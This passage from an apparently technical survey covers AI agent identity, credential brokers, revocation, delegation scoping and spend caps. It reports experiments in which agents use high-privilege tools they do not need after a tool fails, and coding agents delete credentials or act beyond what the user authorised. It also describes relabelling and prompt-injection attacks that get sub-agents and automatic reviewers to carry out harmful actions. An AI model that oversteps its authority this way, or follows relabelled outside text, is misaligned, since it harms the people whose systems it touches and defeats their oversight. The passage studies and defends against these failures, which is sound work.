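| **Valid for 15 minutes** | 18,000 documents | All 1,000 documents in 50 seconds |

The narrower scope limits copying more than the shorter lifetime does. It reduces the loss from 50,000 documents to 1,000, while a 15-minute limit alone still lets the thief copy 18,000, and a faster thief could copy them all.

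A short lifetime matters more if the credential allows changes as well as reading. With a 90-day key, a thief can study the account, wait for a large payment and alter the supplier's bank details weeks after the theft. A 15-minute access token leaves much less time for this, but a thief who still controls the agent can have it request a new token every 15 minutes.

Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Anyone who has such a key can use it, and the key doesn't identify who is using it. It also tends to last a long time and is hard to replace.

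### Credential brokers

A model can reveal any secret in its context, through prompt injection or by mistake. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials. In the exchange above, the harness would handle the access token and the model would only choose the action.

Short-lived credentials are harder to use when a service accepts only a fixed API key. In that case, a credential broker can keep the key and make the authenticated request for the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes vaults that give callers a reference to a credential, called a handle, instead of the credential itself.

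*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker of this kind for agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys in start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. In the new design, a separate program runs beside each agent and holds its keys. The agent sends an ordinary request to this program, which adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. The program can also limit the destination, the size of the message and the rate of requests.

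In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) go further by restricting the agent's actions as well as hiding the key. Their broker gives the agent a narrow permission that it can't pass to another program, and accepts only requests in a prescribed form. So far they have described a prototype and a plan for testing it against prompt injection and tool misuse.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test in which agent code named a connection to a service and completed an authenticated call through a broker without holding a reusable credential. The broker sent no credential to unrelated destinations. The researchers ran the test in their own account, with connections they had configured, so it shows that a broker can keep credentials away from an agent but provides little evidence of how often companies configure this correctly.

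A broker cannot determine whether the agent has a good reason for a request, so an attacker who controls the agent can make any request the broker's rules permit. Hiding the key still helps, because the attacker can't copy it and loses access when the company disconnects the agent. But it does not protect documents if the broker will delete any of them on request.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

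Responders have to both stop an agent and revoke its credentials, because stopping it ends a running program, while revoking a credential changes what other systems will accept. If the company only stops Ava's agent, any sub-agents it started may keep running with their own credentials. If it revokes only one access token, the agent may still have others.

Revocation may also take time to reach the affected service. Resource servers can check many access tokens locally, using a signature and an expiry time. This is fast, but it doesn't show whether a token has been revoked. A resource server can instead check with the authorization server that each token is still active, but this requires an extra call and makes the resource server dependent on the authorization server.

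According to Jones and colleagues, token exchange creates no tight link between the old credential and the new one. Revoking Ava's original grant therefore might not revoke the access tokens that agents have already obtained with it, unless the company's systems pass on the revocation. Kasselman and colleagues suggest a standard for sending revocation notices between services. A service that receives a notice must stop relying on its stored decisions, but services do not have to subscribe.

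Where there are no notices, a retired agent can keep its access until its credentials expire. In Carleton's proposal, the platform signs a short statement of the agent's identity, which the agent exchanges for an access token. Once the agent is retired, the platform signs no more statements for it. If a statement lasts five minutes, as in Carleton's example, and an access token lasts 15, a retired agent could exchange its last statement just before it expires and keep its access for almost 20 minutes.

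OpenAI recommends that responders block new credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to other services. They should then check that previously issued access and delegated work have ended. Cutting off the credential broker prevents new access, but sessions and access tokens it has already supplied may remain valid.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that revokes individual links in a record of who authorised whom. If two managers have independently authorised a shared agent and one withdraws authorisation, the agent keeps its access through the other. This prevents one manager from disrupting another's work, but to cut off the agent in an emergency, the company would have to revoke both links.

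### Where authority should narrow in a chain of agents

Agents often pass parts of a job to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces authority from the user through the organisation that runs the system, the coordinating agent and its sub-agents to the tool that performs the action. Least privilege applies at each step. For Ava's invoices, the chain might look like this:

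| Who acts | What it needs | What it may get instead |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Read one supplier's invoices and orders, and write a report | All of Ava's access |
| Sub-agent that compares March totals | Read that supplier's March invoices and orders | The coordinating agent's credential |
| Storage tool | Read one invoice for one request | The same credential, forwarded by the sub-agent |

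At the July IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use their coordinating agent's credential, so every request appears to come from that agent. Another participant replied that existing OAuth methods could prevent this sharing, though companies would still have to use them.

A credential can come with a complete list of the agents in a delegation chain and still be as broad at the end of the chain as at the start. The token exchange standard lets an access token name earlier agents, but only as history. Jones and colleagues forbid resource servers from using those names to decide on access. McGuinness also warns that the current issuer hasn't necessarily authenticated the earlier agents.

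Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that the infrastructure calculate a narrower scope at each step:

*S(child) = S(parent) ⊓ S_role(child)*

The new scope contains only the resources, actions and types of data that both the parent agent's scope and the child agent's role allow. It also prohibits every combination of actions that either one prohibits. If the parent may read and send, and the child's role allows it to read and delete, the child may only read. Muruaga keeps only the permissions shared along the chain of delegation, whereas Conflux keeps only those shared by everyone who influenced an action.

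Muruaga proves that, under this rule, a child agent can never affect more resources than its parent, as long as the budget the parent has already used also counts against the child. Otherwise an agent could reset its budget by delegating the rest of its work. The proof also assumes that the attacker can't compromise the infrastructure that calculates the scopes.

Existing systems make this calculation difficult. *AI Identity* points out that services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. One might call a permission "read files" and another "view documents", and a program can't automatically tell whether the second is narrower than the first. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) notes that an agent can't narrow an ordinary OAuth access token by itself. It has to go back to the authorization server, which may be inconvenient or impossible when the work crosses several organisations.

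Some other credential formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder add restrictions but not remove them. The coordinating agent could therefore add "March only" before passing its credential to the sub-agent. Kolhe reported in March 2026 that no major identity provider supported these formats natively.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) takes a similar approach. Each agent signs the narrower credential it gives to the next, and rules determine which types of agent may delegate to which and how long the chain can be. When an agent makes a request, the system works back from the last credential to the first, checking that each one is properly signed, is narrower than the one it came from and has not been revoked. If one credential is no longer valid, all the credentials after it fail too.

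Kasselman and colleagues advise against letting a tool forward the agent's access token to the services behind it. The tool can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token, a short-lived credential for one transaction. If the transaction token includes the payment amount, a thief can't use it to make a larger payment.

Bucci and colleagues argue that banning delegation altogether backfires, because agents that can't pass on a small part of their authority may end up sharing the whole credential. They also describe "shadow delegates", tools or sub-agents that an authorised agent brings in without its user's permission. A shadow delegate has no more authority than the agent that called it, and the log may show only that agent's activity.

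### Misuse by a correctly identified agent

Suppose Ava's agent has its own identity, a 15-minute access token for the right folder and permission to email suppliers. It misreads a message and sends one supplier's confidential price list to a competing supplier. Every permission check succeeds. The log correctly identifies Ava and the agent, which helps the company investigate, but by then the competitor has the prices.

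Muruaga's system addresses part of this problem by limiting combinations of actions and having the task's actions and resources declared before work starts. Muruaga tested it by inserting harmful tool calls directly after an agent's first legitimate call, so the results did not depend on whether a model would fall for an attack. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, the system reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. Declaring the task in advance reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation, such as unwanted changes, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

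This is good evidence that agents need task limits as well as identities, but the limits also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The system also does not check whether each argument in a tool call makes sense, so if a task involves emailing suppliers, it can allow an email to the wrong one.

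## Experiments on agents that take more authority than they need

Even when an agent has its own identity and a narrow credential, its harness may offer several tools that can do the same job, and some could do far more damage than others if something went wrong. Researchers have tested how often agents choose powerful tools they don't need and how often they take actions nobody asked for. Several of these experiments involve no attacker.

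### Choosing among tools that would all work

In June 2026, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in which an agent has a task and six tools. Three tools have low privileges and three have high, and any one of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The low-privilege tools use the normal enrolment process. The high-privilege tools include one that forces the entry past the usual checks and one that writes directly to the enrolment database.

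A language model wrote the scenarios, which cover eight fields, from healthcare to cloud infrastructure. Two other models judged whether each tool could do the job alone. Human reviewers then discarded any scenario in which a low-privilege tool could not.

The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as an unavailable server, but a second call succeeds. High-privilege tools work the first time.

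The main measure, the over-privileged tool use rate, is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege tool. A second measure, pre-escalation exploration depth, is the number of different low-privilege tools the agent tries before it first uses a high-privilege one. Depth ranges from zero, when the agent tries no low-privilege tools first, to three, when it tries all of them and the main measure no longer counts the escalation.

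Six of the eleven models had rates above 30%. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, had the highest, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or bypass safeguards than to extend an action to more users or systems. For example, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B escalated in 45.7% of the scenarios where the powerful tools bypassed safeguards, but in only 13.1% of the scenarios where the tools affected more users or systems.

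GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These 53 cases give an overall escalation rate of 9.7%. If every run that had not yet escalated had continued to the next tool, the chance of escalating would have been 0.9% at the first choice, 2.4% after one failure and 6.7% after two. Some runs probably ended sooner, which would make the last two figures higher.

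### The effect of failures

These counts suggest that tool failures make GPT-5.2 more likely to choose high-privilege tools, but they can't prove it, because every low-privilege tool failed at first. An October 2026 rerun, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, used the same 544 scenarios with eight models and added a version without failures for three of them. Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios without failures and escalated prematurely in 56.6% with them. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. This is strong evidence that failures cause most of the escalation in these two models.

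The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, almost never escalated after a failure. Its rate was 12.9% in October, compared with 55.9% in June. The experiments differed in details such as tool order and how the researchers ran the models, so the percentages may depend heavily on the set-up.

The main measure also misses a common kind of escalation. An agent that has tried each low-privilege tool once could still succeed by calling any of them again, but the measure does not count it if the agent escalates instead. The October rerun therefore also recorded any use of a high-privilege tool. The table shows the seven models that both experiments tested:

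| Model | Premature escalation, June | Premature escalation, October | Any high-privilege use, October | Task completed without it, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
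| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool in 87.3% of scenarios, though its score of 18.0% on the main measure makes it look fairly careful. It usually tried each of the three low-privilege tools once before escalating.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any route. In most scenarios it tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. A company might well prefer this, since a person can then decide what to do, but the model's escalation rate is low partly because it stopped early.

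### Training and instructions as remedies

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to make it choose less powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested a refusal-training method called AgentAlign on two small models. On a separate test of harmful requests, Ministral-8B's harm score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A likely explanation is that the tool-use tasks are harmless. A model has no reason to refuse to enrol a student, and learning to refuse doesn't teach it which enrolment tool to use.

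Telling agents to follow least privilege helped more, but in the June tests the benefit weakened after failures. The October rerun used the same instruction and compared it with labels on the tools. Each label gave the type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The results for Qwen3.5-397B were:

| What the researchers added | Premature escalation | Any high-privilege use | Task completed without it |
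|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant labels giving response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

For this model, the instruction alone prevented far more escalation than the privilege labels alone. The irrelevant labels did not help, so the improvement came from the information about privilege and not just from extra text. In a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained even when the researchers replaced 30% of the label values with random numbers. The labels must still come from a trusted source, because an attacker who can edit a tool's description could make a dangerous tool look low-privilege.

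ToolPrivBench may overstate the benefit of instructing agents to retry a failed tool or try others with the same privileges, because a retry always works in its scenarios. Even with this instruction and the labels, Qwen3.5-397B used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so a company that can't accept the risk has to withhold such tools from the agent.

Training on tool choice produced the largest improvement in the June tests. The researchers trained three small Qwen models on about 2,000 examples of careful behaviour, then had them practise on simulated tasks. The basic reward was 1 for finishing with low-privilege tools alone, 0.3 for escalating only after trying all of them, and −1 for escalating sooner. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it acts had the lowest rate, 18.9%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on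 tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

In one scenario, the user asked the agent to correct an article's publication time while the normal editing tool was down for maintenance. Before training, Qwen3-4B switched to an administrator's override. After training, it submitted an ordinary correction request, which timed out, and then resubmitted it successfully.

The practice tasks used the same pattern of failures as the test, so the models may partly have learned that a second call always works. The training also gave some reward for late escalation, which the published rates don't count, so the trained models may still use powerful tools more often than these rates suggest.

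### What simulated tools can show

ToolPrivBench's tools return prewritten text and change nothing. This makes the comparison clean, because the researchers know a low-privilege tool would have worked. The results are good evidence that many models choose carelessly among the tools they are allowed to use, especially after an error.

These experiments are poor evidence of how often agents take more authority than they need in ordinary work. Every scenario offers three powerful tools that the task doesn't need, whereas a sensible company would not give an enrolment agent direct access to its database. Real faults can also last for hours, and an emergency tool might then be the right choice. Retrying also has risks outside a simulation. If a payment tool times out after it has sent the money, a second call may pay the supplier twice.

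### Coding agents on harmless tasks

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless tasks. The agents could run commands and change files in isolated environments. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products deleted the credentials as well.

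Qu and colleagues counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something, or read something sensitive, outside what the user had authorised. The rates for the three models they tested in all four harnesses were:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
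| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The harness made more difference than the model. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's low rates to its design, which has the agent ask before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of premature escalation in both ToolPrivBench experiments, but it overstepped in more than a quarter of its runs in Claude Code. A model that scores well on tool choice may therefore still exceed its authority in a permissive harness.

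Stating the limits of a task reduced overeager behaviour, though the size of the effect is unclear. In 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, removing a statement of what the user had authorised raised the overeager rate by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. For GLM-4.6, the effect shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6 in a larger and more varied set of scenarios.

These rates don't describe everyday use either, because Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios that could separate a scripted careful agent from a scripted reckless one. Their automatic scoring also produced some false alarms. In a sample of 50 runs, human review confirmed 76% of the runs the scoring had flagged, and all the errors came from one type of scenario.

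Agents overstepped in both the ToolPrivBench scenarios and these coding tasks without an attacker. A defence that assumes, as Ji and colleagues do, that agents escalate only under attack would therefore miss a substantial part of the problem.

The October rerun did not include any of the newer models released since the June tests, though one comparison suggests improvement. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave agents 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking the stated limits. Claude Opus 4.8 kept to the limits 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also scored 10 points higher when the tasks had no limits, so its restraint did not come from being less able. But two models from one developer are not enough to establish a trend. ScopeBench also tests a different kind of restraint from ToolPrivBench, whose agents can succeed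 without disobeying.

### When a harness presents outside text as the user's instruction

An agent may also exceed its authority because its harness mislabels the source of an instruction. Developers train models to give more weight to instructions from the system and the user than to text from files, web pages or tool results, but the model has to rely on the harness's labels to tell these sources apart.

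*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that common harness features can change these labels. When an agent hands a task to a sub-agent, the harness presents it as a message from the user, even if the wording came from a stranger's file. Stored goals and scheduled tasks can have the same effect. Outside text can carry even more weight if it ends up in a sub-agent's standing instructions.

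In one test by He and colleagues, an agent running GPT-5.5 read a request to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. The agent recognised the danger and refused, but a sub-agent that received the same request as a task started the server. The researchers then repeated the test with an automatic reviewer, a model that checks each proposed action. The reviewer rated the action high-risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had approved nothing, but the sub-agent's record appeared to contain an order from the user.

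The full experiment covered six harnesses and 13 harmful outcomes, including stolen credentials, a deleted database and remote control of the machine. He and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts at each outcome. Attacks that changed the label to "user" achieved all 13 in every harness, including the three that offer automatic review. The table compares these attacks with older kinds of prompt injection, in which the text keeps its original label:

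| Harness and model | Outcomes achieved by the most successful older attack | Success per attempt after adding relabelling | The same, with automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | Not offered |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
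| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | Not offered |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | Not offered |

Automatic review stopped all the older attacks in the three harnesses that offer it, but made little difference when the attack text appeared to come from the user. Attacks through stored goals and scheduled tasks also achieved all 13 outcomes in the four combinations of harness and feature that He and colleagues tested.

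Models sometimes refused to follow text in their standing instructions. When that text stated the harmful purpose openly, Claude Code refused in all 13 cases, while the other five harnesses each carried out between 7 and 13 without automatic review. The attacks achieved every outcome in every harness when the harmful part was not visible in the instructions.

He and colleagues knew how each harness worked and controlled files in the project, and they adapted their approach for Claude Code because it was more cautious. The success rates therefore describe a well-prepared attacker rather than an average one. The models were also more recent than those in ToolPrivBench, and most of them resisted the older attacks well, but that resistance did not protect them from wrong labels.

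The experiment did not test a fix, but the cause of the problem suggests that harnesses should label text with its source when they pass it on, so that neither the model nor a reviewer mistakes a stranger's words for the user's. Limits outside the model, such as narrow permissions, would still apply when the labels are wrong.

### A small test of limits on a cloud agent

In May 2026, *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* reported a test of several such limits. The agent ran on GPT-5.1 and could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start automated jobs. Each of the four scenarios ran ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one, for 80 runs.

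| Unsafe behaviour | Safeguard | Unsafe runs, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands when file tools would do | A list of permitted tools | 40% to 0% | 70% to 60% |
| Following instructions planted in a file | A filter on what the agent reads | 90% to 50% | 100% to 100% |
| Reaching secrets left in its environment | Removing the secrets | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% |
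| Running a job that sends secrets out | Checking the job against a policy | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% |

The filter was the only safeguard that had to recognise malicious text, and half the runs were still unsafe with it in place. It also added far more running time than the others, because the agent kept retrying to get around the filtered content. The other three safeguards removed a tool or a secret, or checked what a job would do, and no unsafe runs remained.

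This supports putting limits outside the model, but ten runs is a small number. An agent that misbehaved a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of ten clean runs. The test also used a single model and artificial scenarios, so the high rates of misbehavior before the safeguards are not estimates for real cloud agents.

### Mandatory access control and its cost

SEAgent, a defence that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that the agent can't override. It blocked every attack in their benchmarks. Without SEAgent, planted instructions succeeded in 39.1% of attempts on AgentDojo, and on InjecAgent, another set of simulated attacks, instructions planted in the databases that agents consult succeeded in about 50% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of harm.

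Some of the rules fitted the tests closely. One stops an agent from sending sensitive personal data through an email tool, and InjecAgent's data-theft attacks all use email. An attacker who could send data out another way would get past this rule, though another rule might still stop the attack. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks that pass from one agent to another and relied on a worked example.

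To measure lost usefulness, they ran SEAgent on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks with no attacks. The table gives the share of tool calls that the agent got right:

| Tools needed for the task | Undefended agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 66.7% | 77.8% |

Overall, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, and all of the loss was in tasks that needed two tools. Much of this loss may come from the way SEAgent handles memory rather than from blocked actions. SEAgent clears the agent's context after each exchange with the user, and a separate model selects which earlier information to restore. Ji and colleagues also ran a version of the test that put each conversation into a single request and switched this memory off. Accuracy on two-tool tasks then fell only from 79.3% to 71.3%, and SEAgent blocked none of them. However, the two versions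 of the test also differ in other ways.

SEAgent wrongly blocked two of the longer tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. SEAgent stopped it because unverified outside text had influenced a sensitive action. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also let text that anyone can edit influence a medical record.

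Switching on the memory also lengthened a short, one-tool task from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds and increased its use of model tokens by about 35%. In longer conversations among several agents, SEAgent used 32% to 39% fewer model tokens than an undefended system and completed slightly more tasks. But Ji and colleagues didn't enforce any security rules in those conversations, so the results don't measure how much useful work the rules would block.

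The rules in these tests would probably not stop the enrolment agent in ToolPrivBench from forcing an entry past the usual checks. They apply to untrusted text, untrusted agents and personal data on its way to an email tool, but the enrolment agent has only received an error message from one of its own tools. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule. A company could write a rule against using the override tool, but if it already knows that enrolment never requires that tool, it can leave it out of the agent's toolset.

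## What loops cost, and tests of spend caps

Retrying a failed tool is usually safer than switching to a more powerful one, but each retry costs money. A retry late in a run costs more than an early one because, at every step, the provider (the company that runs the model) bills for the whole record of previous steps as well as for anything new.

### The cost of a long run

Suppose an agent's first prompt, with its instructions and tool descriptions, contains *P* model tokens, and each tool result adds another *T*. The first call has an input of *P*, the second *P* + *T*, and call number *n* has *P* + (*n* − 1)*T*. Over *N* calls, this adds up to

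*Cumulative input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T*

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why long runs are expensive. The provider bills for the first tool result *N* − 1 times, the second *N* − 2 times, and so on. In a long run these repeated charges make up nearly all of the total, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the cost.

The table uses a first prompt of 5,000 model tokens, tool results of 2,000 and an illustrative price of $3 per million:

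| Turns | Input of the last call | Cumulative input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43,000 | 480,000 | $1.44 |
| 40 | 83,000 | 1.76 million | $5.28 |
| 200 | 403,000 | 40.8 million | $122.40 |

Ten times as many turns cost 85 times as much. The formula leaves out the model's replies, which cost money to generate and then become part of the record. It also assumes that the harness keeps the whole record, but some harnesses shorten it as it approaches the model's context limit, which slows the growth in cost.

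*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents used on average 3,500 times as many model tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task, and that input tokens accounted for most of the cost. Usage also varied widely between runs of the same problem, especially for the most expensive problems, which makes it hard to choose a spend cap. A cap close to the average will cut off some ordinary runs, but one high enough to let nearly all of them finish will also let a looping agent spend a lot before it is stopped.

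### Retries, sub-agents and caching

If a call to the model fails and the harness sends it again unchanged, the company pays at most twice for that call. If a tool fails and its error message enters the record, the retry takes an extra turn and every later call includes the error. If each of 20 steps fails once this way, with error messages as long as ordinary results, the run takes 40 turns and costs almost 3.7 times as much as a run without failures.

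Sub-agents can make a job cheaper or more expensive. Ten sub-agents that each start with a fresh 5,000-token prompt and take 20 turns use 4.8 million tokens in total. One agent would need 40.8 million for the same 200 turns, because each turn would include every earlier result. But if the ten sub-agents only repeat each other's work, the company pays for the same 20-turn job ten times. If each of them then starts ten more, those hundred agents use another 48 million tokens.

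Prompt caching lowers the price of repeated text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, charges 1.25 times its normal input price to store text for five minutes. On most models, reading the stored text back costs a tenth of the normal price. If every call in the example reads the earlier record from the cache and stores only what is new, the input costs become:

| Turns | Without caching | With caching |
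|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.44 | $0.29 |
| 200 | $122.40 | $13.63 |

The long run still costs 47 times as much as the short one, because the company still pays for the repeated text, though at a lower price. The discount also depends on timing. If a slow tool delays the last of the 200 calls by more than five minutes, the stored record expires and the company has to pay to store all 403,000 model tokens again, which makes that call about 12 times as expensive.

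Caching saves less in practice than in the best case. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested it in 500 agent sessions, using four models from three providers and instructions of 10,000 model tokens. Caching reduced costs by 41% to 80%.

### Designs of spend cap

Companies use several kinds of limit, and not all of them stop further spending:

| Design | What it does | How a loop can get past it |
|---|---|---|
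| Monthly tally | Compares the month's bill with a budget | The run may have finished before anyone sees the total |
| Alert | Sends a message at a threshold | Spending continues until somebody reads the message and acts |
| Turn limit | Stops the agent after a fixed number of steps | Large tool results make each step expensive |
| Check after each call | Stops the agent once its spending has passed the cap | The call that passes the cap has already run |
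| Reservation before each call | Sets aside the call's estimated maximum cost, and refuses the call if that doesn't fit | The estimate may be too low |

A turn limit is a poor substitute for a spending limit. In the earlier example, 20 turns used 480,000 model tokens. If the tool returned 50,000 model tokens each time instead of 2,000, the same 20 turns would use 9.6 million.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compared these designs on a retry loop taken from a catalogue of real overspending incidents, with a cap of 2 cents. Three agent frameworks with turn limits and two systems that checked spending after each call all exceeded the cap in 30 out of 30 runs. Khan's own program, which reserves the estimated cost before each call, never did. In a test with other models and a cap of about half a cent, spending under turn limits reached 14 times the cap.

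Khan set the models to give the same answer each time, so the 30 runs of each system were nearly identical and are closer to one observation than 30. A further 160 runs with more varied settings are better evidence. In all of them, the reservations kept spending within the cap and blocked no call that would have fitted.

Caps in real products also depend on how a company sets them up. *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes per-session limits in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from agents to model providers, and gives an example of 25 calls and $5. The calling software supplies the session's identifier, so if it opened a new session for every retry, the count would restart each time. The call count also expires after an hour by default, which may give a slow loop a fresh allowance.

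LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes two other gaps. The gateway compares its global budget with spending recorded in a database, and without a connected database, it lets calls through without reporting an error. If an API key belongs to a team, the gateway applies the team's budgets and ignores the key owner's personal budget. In either case, a company could easily believe it had a working cap, so it should try to exceed the cap before relying on it.

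### The race between parallel workers

Suppose five workers share a $10 budget and have already spent $9. All five check the total at the same moment and see $1 left, so each starts a call that costs $0.80. Each worker's check was correct, but the total reaches $13.

Reservations can prevent this. When one worker reserves $0.80, the committed total rises to $9.80 and the system refuses the other four. But the system has to check the total and record the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise it could check the total for all five workers before recording a reservation for any of them.

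*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, likewise distinguishes a check that holds no money from a reservation that does. It also charges a sub-agent's use to every agent above it. If the system can establish that a call never started, it releases the reservation. If it can't tell what happened and has no better measurement, it charges the full amount.

Microsoft found a similar fault while building TokenOps, its tool for limiting the cost of an agent's run. Two agents worked on one run with a $2 cap, but each ran in a separate process and counted its own spending from zero. Together they could spend $4, yet every test passed. Microsoft fixed the fault by having both agents use a shared ledger.

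Khan tested the race directly. Three workers shared a budget, and each tried to make a call that cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The system estimated each call at 31 units. Khan ran each arrangement 30 times:

| Arrangement | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared count, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One shared count, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
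| A separate share for each worker | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| A separate share for each worker | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock makes the other workers wait while one checks the total and reserves its money. Khan wrote the version with separate shares in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject any program that copies a budget or reuses it after passing it on, so a programmer can't introduce this race by accident. But the shared count with a lock, written in ordinary Python, stayed within the budget just as reliably.

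When one agent makes one call at a time, there is no race condition. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. Most companies can therefore cap spending with a single counter that every call has to go through, plus a lock if several agents share it, without adopting a new programming language.

### What the estimates get wrong

The length of a model's answer is unknown until the model finishes, so a system has to reserve enough budget for the longest answer it allows. Khan's default estimates averaged 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. An adaptive version lowered the median to 2.1 times. Having the provider count the model tokens first made the estimates almost exact, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

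The system returns the unused money after each call, so over-reservation affects a single agent mainly near the end of its budget. It affects parallel workers throughout. If a call costs $0.50 but the system reserves $3, a $10 budget allows only three calls at once instead of 20. Khan's experiment shows the same effect on a small scale. The shared count with a lock allowed one call when the budget could have paid for two, and the separate shares at the lower budget allowed none.

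Reservations can also be too small. Many current models generate reasoning that the provider bills for but doesn't show. According to Khan, this hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the limit on answer length used to set the reservation may not cover it. Khan's guarantee excludes such models, which is a serious gap. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's limit on reasoning first, with a budget for the whole session as a backup.

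The system also needs accurate reports of what each call used. If a user cancels an answer halfway, the final usage report may never arrive, although the provider still bills for the work. Khan simulated the effect of incomplete reports in 1,000 sessions for each case:

| Usage the provider reports | Sessions over the cap | Average overspend |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 666 | 14% |
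| A fifth | 1,000 | 138% |

When the simulated system compared its records with the true bill after every three calls, the last case improved to 593 sessions over the cap and an average overspend of 23%. Checking this often would require a provider that publishes billing data almost immediately.

### Attacks that inflate the bill

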